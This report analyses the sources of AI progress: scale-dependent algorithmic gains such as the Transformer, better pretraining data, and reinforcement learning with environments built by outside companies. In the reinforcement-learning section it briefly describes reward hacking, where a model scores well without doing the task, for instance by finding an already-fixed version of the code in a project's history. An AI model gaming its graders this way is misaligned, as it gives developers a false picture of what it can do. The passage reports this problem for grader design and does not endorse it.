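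The regression's estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times 3,360. Better data and untested methods could explain the difference, or the estimate could be too high.

### How one old invention can look like years of progress

Scale dependence makes it hard to say when progress happened. Suppose a lab switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, when the Transformer is ten times as efficient. It then leaves its methods alone and increases its training compute tenfold every two years:

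| Year | Training compute | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the 2018 Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10^20 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 10 | 1 |
| 2020 | 10^21 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10^22 FLOP | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 60 | 1 |
| 2024 | 10^23 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 145 | 1 |

The measured efficiency gain depends on which model is used as the reference. After 2018, efficiency improves by 56% a year relative to the LSTM but doesn't improve relative to the 2018 Transformer. Both measurements are correct, and the lab has invented nothing since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues get a similar result from their own curves, where a series of growing Transformers with identical methods gains 63% a year on LSTMs and 0% a year on ordinary Transformers.

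Much of what analysts count as software progress may therefore have needed bigger training runs as well as better ideas. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies how AI progress might accelerate, compares two figures from the paper's first version. The total gain by 2025 was 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the progress depended on larger runs. Most of the rest came from the one-time switch to Transformers.

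It's less certain that this mistake applies to the 2024 regression. A commenter on a post about the paper points out that the regression includes many Transformers, trained at different times and scales. If later ones were no better than earlier ones at the same compute, the regression should in principle have shown no progress among them. In practice, compute and time rose together in the data, so the method can't separate their effects well. In their later benchmark study, Ho and colleagues explicitly assume that gains are the same at every scale and leave scale dependence to future work.

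Davidson argued in November 2026 that the problem is small for the figures that labs calculate internally. The issue matters to Davidson because it bears on a debate about whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. Such a speed-up is less likely if past gains depended on growing compute. Davidson agrees with the direction of this argument but guesses that labs compare their methods every few months, so compute grows little between comparisons.

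In Davidson's invented example of a company whose training compute triples in a year, the measured gain falls from about 3.3 to 2.5 when the company tests both sets of methods at last year's compute. The LSTM experiments suggest that a distortion of this size is realistic. If compute triples between two measurements, even an advantage that grows as fast as the Transformer's did will be overstated by a factor of only about 1.5. Over eleven years in which frontier compute grew by many orders of magnitude, the same exponents give a factor in the hundreds. Davidson's reply is therefore convincing for a lab that uses last year's methods as its reference, but it doesn't support historical estimates that go back to 2012. Only labs know how often they make this comparison and what they find at fixed compute.

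### How far the small experiments can be trusted

The weakest part of the Gundlach study is the extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, accepts that scale dependence is important but notes that the LSTM runs stop below 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. Over that range, a small error in an exponent produces a very large error in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860.

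The two large changes still accounted for most of the total in every case, so the ranking is more reliable than the number. But these results could have the same problem as Kaplan's rule, which was wrong partly because its curves were fitted to models that were too small.

The LSTM may also have had worse settings than the Transformer. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings narrowed the gap between SGD and AdamW, and they might also narrow the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer.

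Some of the modern methods were also at a disadvantage. The models saw only 128 tokens at a time, but developers adopted rotary encodings largely because they handle longer texts. Other methods mainly make training more stable, a benefit that hardly shows up in a small experiment but matters a great deal to a lab that has spent months on one large run.

The estimate of a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models is probably too low. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, but their estimates differ widely. One is sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP, and the other is 20-fold at 10^20. If the true gain were sevenfold, the total would rise from 3,360-fold to almost 12,000-fold, and there would be three large scale-dependent changes instead of two.

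Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested scale dependence in a different way. They added methods to a basic GPT-2-style model at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured how many training steps each version needed to match the basic model's final loss:

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
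| Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing data between parts of the attention mechanism | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to run attention on a chip) | 3.48 | 1.80 |

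The two attention methods made the smaller model worse but barely harmed the larger one. This difference fits Sanderson and colleagues' classification of the methods as compute-dependent. But neither method improved the larger model, so the claim that they help at scale depends on other papers.

The combined gain from the methods classified as compute-independent fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, the gain would soon disappear. The experiment is too limited to show whether it would, because it covered only two model sizes and stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in full training. Still, the drop is a reason to doubt that a gain measured on a small model will carry over unchanged to a frontier model.

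### What the ablations leave out

Gundlach and colleagues tested published methods from a period ending in 2023. They left out post-training and didn't run experiments on data. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Growing returns to old inventions can't explain that improvement, and better data is a more plausible cause.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) tried to extend the count to the present. The analysis covers only the core learning algorithm, such as the architecture and optimiser, and leaves out data, post-training, hardware-specific work and methods for handling long texts. Byrnes estimates that improvements to this algorithm, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate is the product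 of roughly 3 for mixture-of-experts models, up to 1.5 for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for everything they missed.

The last of these is a guess, and Byrnes admits to having no experience of training language models. Byrnes put the total at 3 to 5 in the first version of the post, then raised it after commenters listed many newer methods that the ablations hadn't covered. These included ways to balance the load between experts, training models to predict several tokens at once, and the Muon optimiser, which one commenter credits with a factor of 2 on its own. Gundlach's team replied that many of these methods are important but fall outside the period they studied.

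Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described faster progress in a 2025 essay that Byrnes discusses. Amodei wrote that frontier companies often find improvements that multiply efficiency by about 1.2, sometimes by 2, and very occasionally by 10. He guessed that the total gain was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes gains that outsiders already count as compute, such as those from engineering that keeps chips busy as a cluster grows.

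That may be part of the explanation. But labs also keep their best methods secret, so outside ablations can't measure them. The interaction effects in the small Transformer suggest another reason to be cautious about the insiders' numbers. Labs that multiply the gains from individual methods, instead of measuring all the methods together, will get too high a total.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, provides a check on the rate of progress at small scale. Contestants try to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as quickly as possible, using eight H100 chips. The model may use at most about 124 million parameters per token, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Every record comes with its code and training curve, so analysts can see exactly what changed, which is almost never possible with frontier models.

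Gundlach used Claude to estimate the training FLOP behind each record and found a total reduction of roughly 30-fold. This is equivalent to 1.6-fold a year over the seven years since GPT-2 came out in 2019. The ablation study found almost the same rate, 1.58-fold a year, for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP.

The match is less impressive than it looks, partly because the contest has existed for only about two of the seven years, so the rate depends on its starting point being representative of 2019 methods. Most of the gain in the ablation study also comes from the switch to Transformers, whereas the speedrun starts from a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, when the two periods overlap, the ablation study predicts a gain of only 2.85, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.8. Gundlach suggests that contestants have over-optimised for this one task and that the ablations probably missed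 some real innovations.

Claude also sorted the records by their main kind of change, such as architecture or optimiser. Architecture contributed the most, but that category covers most changes to the model's design, such as new activation functions and extra connections that skip over layers. Many records combined several kinds of change, so the ranking is rough. Almost all of the speed-up came from using fewer operations rather than from running the same operations faster. The contest holds the training text fixed, so it can't measure the effect of better data.

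Some of these methods probably won't help frontier models. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some are unlikely to scale, and Gundlach suspects that others work only at one particular size. But a test with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 gave gains almost as large as those at 124 million parameters. That is encouraging for the methods as a group, though 1.5 billion is still very small by frontier standards.

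### Who can find the improvements that matter

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large AI developers more than small ones. Switching to the same published method, the Transformer, might have cut a university group's compute needs by a factor of ten and a frontier lab's by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

Smaller groups may also be able to discover such methods. Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that large labs have a strong advantage, because the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But of the two biggest changes, one supports this argument and the other counts against it.

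The Transformer's advantage was already visible at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured a sixfold efficiency gain at 10^15 FLOP, which a single modern chip can perform in a few seconds. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the basic Transformer in the original paper matched the best earlier English-to-French translation system with about a twentieth of the compute. In speech recognition, however, LSTMs were more efficient at small scale. A small group could have found the Transformer, even though a large lab had the most to gain from it.

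By the formula above, the Chinchilla correction saves no compute at 10^19 FLOP and only about 20% at 10^20, so it was very hard to notice at small scale. Byrnes adds that finding the error required a series of expensive training runs. In this case, only an organisation with a lot of compute could have made the discovery or had much reason to look for it.

Large runs are also necessary for rejecting bad ideas. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A lab that can't afford the larger test may adopt a method that doesn't improve its final model.

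Davidson had earlier objected to the idea that discovery needs frontier-scale compute, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100s. This seems right, and it means that a leading lab's advantage comes from its research compute rather than from the final training run. A lab doesn't need to train a frontier model to test each idea, but it does need experiments large enough to show how the gain changes with scale.

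Growing compute also reduces how much any single discoverer matters. Forethought points out that a scale-dependent method becomes easier to notice as training runs get larger, because its advantage eventually exceeds what careful tuning of the old method could achieve. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a very poor first attempt at one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, and it's hard to imagine every lab missing it.

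## How much comes from better training data?

In small experiments, better data has saved more compute since 2019 than better training methods have. This is much less certain for frontier models, and some of the most effective data techniques mainly help labs behind the frontier catch up.

### How engineers build a training set

Most pretraining text comes from the web, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Engineers extract the readable text from each page's code, remove duplicates and discard obvious junk. The result is still enormous and very uneven in quality. DCLM-RefinedWeb, a research collection made this way, contains 24 trillion tokens, including many near-duplicates.

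The next step is to filter the text with a classifier, a small model that scores every document. The developers of DCLM, an open dataset, trained theirs to pick out documents that resemble simple explanations from a Reddit forum or sample answers to instructions. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), this simple classifier beat more elaborate methods. But the developers found which examples to use by trial and error, training models on the filtered text and checking their benchmark scores.

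Engineers also choose how much text to take from each source. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a project that stopped two pilot runs at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, then changed the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics, books and papers for the main run. The team judged progress partly by how much post-training could still improve the model. A model's scores can level off during pretraining while it is still learning things that post-training can build on.

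Labs also create text that the web doesn't contain. Some of it is synthetic data, which a model writes by rephrasing web pages as clear explanations or by acting as the teacher in distillation. Labs also pay experts to write examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites financial models in Excel, where existing data may show the finished spreadsheet but not the steps for building it.

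### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really data progress. Epoch AI, in its essay on software progress, calls his argument the best one for that position.

Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. It has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. Millidge thinks the data explains nearly all of the difference. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Microsoft's Phi models, which are small but were trained on a lot of synthetic text, also do well for their size. Millidge also points out that labs pay data companies, which they would be unlikely to do if the data didn't help.

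Millidge acknowledges that this argument rests on experience rather than a controlled test. Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so training took more compute for a model of the same size, and the model received more post-training. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of text quality. Labs' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much it improves their models.

Millidge proposed a better test. Researchers would train four models with the same compute, one for each combination of a 2022 or 2025 training recipe with a 2022 or 2025 dataset. If the old recipe with new data did much better than the new recipe with old data, Millidge would be right.

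### Old recipes with new data

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author published a test very close to this one, *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one open recipe, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo 2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on the whole web and uses a classifier to predict which text will improve a model.

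They trained combinations of these with up to 10^19 FLOP and chose the best model size for each. They then compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The last row of the table compounds their yearly rate of 1.57 over six years.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 3.7 |
| Newer data | 12.0 |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 44 |
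| Both, as measured | about 15 |

Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipe as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the compute savings overlap a lot, since the joint gain is only about a third of the product of the separate gains. Data's share therefore depends on which change is added first. If both separate gains are relative to the 2019 baseline, data accounts for more than half of the logarithmic gain in either order, with 92% if added first and 52% if added second.

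The choice of datasets and benchmarks also affects the result. The Pile, a diverse collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because their benchmarks test little of what papers, code and legal opinions teach. The error bars on the recipe figure understate its uncertainty, because Patel and Han tuned little besides the learning rate.

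The biggest limitation is scale, since 10^19 FLOP is a millionth of a 10^25 FLOP run. Patel and Han give two reasons why the experiment might overstate the importance of data at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so bad text harms them more. As in the ablation studies, small runs also show little of the benefit of methods that keep training stable. On the other hand, the experiment didn't cover synthetic or expert-written data, which frontier labs use heavily.

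There is some evidence on how filtering changes with scale. The team behind *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, which included researchers at Apple, trained over 500 models with between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert questions from benchmark training sets, along with 10 million web documents, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
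2. Rank the documents by how close they are to any of the questions.
3. Train a fast classifier to recognise the top-ranked documents, then use it to filter the whole collection.

This gave a compute-equivalent gain of 2.1 over DCLM's filtered dataset and 4.7 over unfiltered text. The best setting became less strict as models grew, keeping only the top 3% of the text at 10^20 FLOP but about 30% at 10^23 FLOP. This supports the idea that large models need less selective data, but careful selection still helped, with a gain of at least 1.8 over DCLM at every scale tested.

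### What the GPT-2 replications show

GPT-2 is now cheap to reproduce, which provides another way to measure progress. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained a version on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that a classifier selected for educational value. It matched the largest GPT-2 model's score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens. Gundlach estimates that the original processed about 100 billion, which suggests a three- to fourfold gain in data efficiency. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the gain was around tenfold.

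Gundlach doubts that most of this comes from better text. OpenAI probably trained on the same small dataset ten or more times, whereas the replications generally used each document once. OpenAI also probably chose a poor balance between model size and data. It could have avoided much of the waste by collecting more text of the same quality. Gundlach guesses that better text, with the amount held fixed, was worth a factor of two to four.

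Karpathy's later project, nanochat, has produced a more striking number. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026), the cost of matching the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 benchmarks falls from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73, or roughly 600-fold. Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data but doesn't divide the gain among them. Byrnes suggested this split:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
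|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 6 | Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 30% more FLOP each year |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 | guess |
| Code that suits the hardware better | 2.5 | guess |
| Better data | 8 | guess |

The factors multiply to exactly 600 because Byrnes was looking for a plausible combination that would explain the total, not estimating each one independently. Even the hardware factor is open to dispute, since Gundlach calculated an 11-fold improvement from the rental prices and peak speeds of the two kinds of chip. If that is right and Byrnes's other two guesses stay the same, the factor for data drops from 8 to 4.4.

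The learning algorithm and data together contribute a factor of 40 in Byrnes's split, well above the 15 that Patel and Han measured. This may be partly because Patel and Han chose the best model size for every combination, which removes some of the waste in OpenAI's original run. Nanochat also uses newer methods than OLMo 2.

A later change to nanochat gives a more direct measurement. In March 2026, switching from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. That saved 27%, compared with 9% for the previous two records combined. The new run also used a shallower network and a different training length, so the dataset may not account for the whole saving. Scores also varied between seven identical runs. Three fell just short of GPT-2, though the average was slightly above it.

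Karpathy had already tried several other datasets, including DCLM, and each had made nanochat worse. DCLM performed well in other researchers' experiments, so a dataset's advantage in one setup may not carry over to another. Data engineers have to train models to find out, which is one reason data work also needs research compute.

### Why benchmarks show more of the gain than loss does

A model trained on more mathematics and textbooks may answer science questions much better without predicting old newspaper articles any better, so its loss on those articles won't reflect the gain. Nanochat's loss fell when it switched to ClimbMix, but according to its notes, the losses before and after the switch are not comparable because the data had changed.

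In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Models trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve relating the two losses, whatever their size. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, while replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, hardly moved it.

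So a better architecture usually improves a model's benchmark results by lowering its general loss, whereas better data can also improve them even when that loss stays the same. However, the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters, and frontier models may behave differently.

The 22,000-fold estimate of software progress relies on perplexity, so it probably misses much of the benefit from better data. Millidge could be right about benchmark progress even if better data explains little of the 22,000-fold gain.

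Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total because they thought the available figures were too uncertain. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, although DCLM's makers report a tenfold gain for their dataset. Fogelson, a co-author, later stressed that they don't claim data must account for the remaining gap.

Gains that appear only on benchmarks could come from choosing training data that resembles the tests. The Apple experiments suggest this is part of the explanation. When the team selected text that resembled its ten test benchmarks, the models did best on those ten but lost some broader ability. When the team selected text that resembled 39 other benchmarks, the models still did as well on the original ten as models trained on the usual datasets, or better. So some of the improvement carries over to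 tasks the team didn't target.

Even narrow gains are valuable if the benchmark resembles work that people want done. A model that has practised thousands of accounting tasks is better at accounting, but its higher score does not show that it will do equally well on unfamiliar work.

### Does better data move the frontier?

Open datasets probably help followers more than leaders. Most of those that Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, which frontier labs can filter themselves. A frontier lab gains from a new open dataset only if the dataset's makers found a technique that the lab had missed, whereas the same dataset saves a university or start-up years of work.

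Some of the reported savings are large. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* reports that OLMo 3, an open model, matches a version of Qwen3 after training on about a sixth as many tokens. It also cites a 7.7-fold training speed-up from systematically rephrasing web documents. But matching an existing open model does not advance the frontier, and the two models differ in more than their data. The speed-up also leaves out the compute used for rephrasing.

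Distillation tends even more strongly to help followers, because it needs a better model to learn from. Byrnes thinks it is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year. A commenter objected that distillation should bring only a single jump in efficiency. Byrnes replied that a small model learns more from a stronger teacher, so small models keep improving as long as other work keeps advancing the frontier.

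Patel (2026) argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones because data is the main driver of progress. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers through its public interface, but they can't copy its training settings or small architectural improvements that way. If Patel is right, data moves the frontier but gives the leader only a short advantage. However, followers can also catch up by reading published methods, hiring experienced researchers or buying more chips, so the short lag is weak evidence that data is the main driver.

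Distillation by followers can't account for all the measured software progress either. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis to focus on frontier models, and still found rapid progress. Epoch AI cites this in its essay as a reason to doubt that data alone explains the measured progress.

A frontier lab can also use a form of distillation to improve its own best model. It can let the model work on a problem for a long time, keep the good answers and train the next model to produce them more quickly. Patel sees reinforcement learning as a version of this, in which the lab uses compute to find successful attempts and then trains on them.

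Expert-written data is the strongest candidate for moving the frontier directly, because rivals can't download it. The work is very specific. Patel describes job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Each skill, Patel says, takes at least hundreds of experts. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples.

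Epoch AI's essay says OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions on data and related expenses. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. In June 2026, Patel put the whole data industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year and expected it to reach tens of billions soon. These figures include RL environments, so they don't show how much labs pay for written examples. They also leave out what labs spend on salaries and compute for filtering and mixing data, which is the kind of data work with the best experimental evidence.

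Better data may become harder to produce as it approaches the level of the best human experts. Filtering can remove text far below this level, and hiring experts can add more text close to it. Forethought argues that to go further, labs will have to create better examples than any person has written. This should slow progress but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Experts already build practice tasks on which a model can learn to outperform them.

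## How much comes from reinforcement learning and the environments built for it?

OpenAI's models improved greatly between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Reinforcement learning (RL) is probably the main cause, although some of the gain comes from having models generate more reasoning before they answer. Outside companies build many of the practice tasks for RL, so their work contributes directly to frontier models.

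### One cycle of training

Suppose a lab wants a model to get better at repairing software. It sets up an environment that contains a real project with a known bug, along with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The lab gives the model a task, such as fixing the bug so that a failing test passes.
2. The model attempts the task many times, perhaps 64. Its choice of words is partly random, so the rollouts differ.
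3. A grader scores each rollout. For a bug, the grader can be a program that runs the project's tests and awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For a written report, it may be another model with a marking scheme.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the better rollouts more likely.

GRPO, a widely used algorithm for the last step, compares rollouts of the same task. Leaving out a scaling factor, each rollout gets this weight in the update:

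weight = score − average score of all rollouts of that task

If 2 of the 64 rollouts succeed, the average is 0.03, so each success gets a weight of +0.97 and each failure −0.03. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

A task is therefore useful only if it is neither too hard nor too easy. For Epoch AI's *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026), Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and environment companies. Several wanted the model to pass a task at least 2% to 3% of the time. At a 2% pass rate, a batch of 64 rollouts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is only 6%, and most of the computing used on the task is wasted.

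One interviewee suggested a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. As the model learns from the easier ones, some of the impossible ones become possible, especially if the tasks share skills. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, the lab might drop it.

### Where the engineering goes

Coding tasks are in the highest demand, and engineers can partly automate making them. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how the SWE-rebench project does this. The project starts with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 30,000 public projects. A language model works out how to install each program, and the system then runs the program's tests before and after the change. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails beforehand and the change fixes every failing test without breaking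 anything that worked before. About 5% of the pull requests, or 21,336 tasks, remain after filtering.

Another project, SWE-smith, creates more tasks from each program by adding bugs to working code. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

To train models on office work, engineers usually build copies of programs such as Excel, Slack or Airbnb, fill them with realistic data and write a grader that checks the result. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, but only if it behaves like the original. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies are too buggy to be useful.

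Writing a reliable grader is hard because models find ways to score well without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. In a coding environment, for example, a model may look through the project's history and find a later version in which someone already fixed the bug. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to close such loopholes.

The training system also has to stay stable while it runs thousands of these simulations. Kourabi and Patel report that Moonshot, the Chinese lab that develops Kimi, has infrastructure that can run more than 10,000 at once. The model keeps changing during training, so slow rollouts may come from an outdated copy, and learning from too many outdated rollouts can make training unstable. A founder told Barber and Denain that large-scale RL is hard enough that trailing labs often prefer to fine-tune on examples of successful attempts.

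### Equal loss, different ability

The clearest evidence that post-training moves the frontier comes from models with nearly the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. Kaplan published several such cases in December 2026, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). 机器之心 reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
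| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Loss can only be meaningfully compared between models from the same company. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

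The result also holds on Epoch AI's public index, where the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.8, GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 and o3 scores 146.8. The 17-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is smaller than on Anthropic's private index, but it is still about as much as the frontier gained in two years at its pace before 2024.

Large gains outside pretraining also came after the first reasoning models. In 2026, Anthropic's loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248 between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but the capability score rose from 169.9 to 174.6. Fable 5.2 then gained a similar 4.8 points with a much larger fall in loss, to 0.237.

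### What else changed

Equal loss makes it unlikely that better general text prediction caused these gains, but it doesn't show that RL caused all of them. The models also differ in how much compute they use to answer a question. According to an August 2025 Epoch AI analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, which multiplies its output by another 10 to 20.

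Other parts of post-training changed too. OpenAI trained o1 with RL but also fine-tuned it on written examples of reasoning. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 2.9 points more than its predecessor at the same loss. Data is another possible cause, because better training text can raise benchmark scores without lowering general loss. The effects of data are also hard to separate from those of RL, since labs save successful rollouts and train later models on them.

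The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 has a similar weakness. OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the reasoning training it gave o3, so the comparison can't show how strong a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 would have been. It does show that an older pretrained model with that training could beat a better pretrained model without it.

Ivanov offers a broader estimate, based on 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. In a regression on base-model loss and release date, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year at the same loss, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% of the rate at which the best open-weight models improved over the period, so roughly half of their progress came from something other than lower base-model loss.

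That half includes longer thinking and distillation as well as RL. But all 19 models already used reasoning, so the estimate leaves out the one-time jump when developers introduced it. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models, which can't learn from a stronger leader in the same way.

### A tenfold gain, but only half of it from training

In an August 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to express the benefit of reasoning as a compute-equivalent gain. They fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of earlier GPT models to their scores on a benchmark. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model, then divided that by the compute of the model the reasoning model was probably built on.

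On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks, the central estimate was around 10, but results ranged from about 1 to 100. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute of these models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking longer. The two contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, a tenfold total would mean a factor of roughly 3 from each. A factor of 3 is very large for a single change in training, but the other factor of 3 comes from longer thinking, which users pay for with every answer.

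These numbers are all rough. The Claude estimate assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is just 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The method also counts improvements in pretraining techniques as compute, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small. At the high end, the gain refers to training runs that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text.

The benefit was fairly widespread. About 10% of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken hardly benefited.

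### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 makes sense given how little compute it had been using for post-training. Epoch AI writes that until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

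Epoch illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining budget adds $400 million, while tripling the post-training budget adds $4 million. If both increases bring the same benefit, each extra dollar spent on post-training yields 100 times as much. Epoch also estimates that with the new methods, $20 million of pretraining could match what had previously taken $200 million.

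OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the computing power for experiments and enough good post-training data. A larger model takes longer to run through training environments, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released GPT-5 in August 2025, with an ECI score 13 points above GPT-4.5's.

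Kourabi and Patel say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series are all built on GPT-4o, and that post-training therefore drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's loss curve, where GPT-4.5 is the main exception. The matching losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 support part of this account, namely that o1 and o3 are built on GPT-4o.

Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even as the final training run shrank.

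Scaling post-training also couldn't keep taking so much less compute than scaling pretraining. Epoch cites one estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would catch up in eight months, and tripling it would then take as much compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since returned to improving its pretraining, as its loss curve shows, but it has not published the compute figures needed to check the prediction.

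### The 2024 acceleration

Progress across the frontier sped up around the time labs adopted reasoning. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, also began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI, so reasoning models can't have caused a change in April. But few models set a new record in any given year, which makes the estimated date very imprecise.

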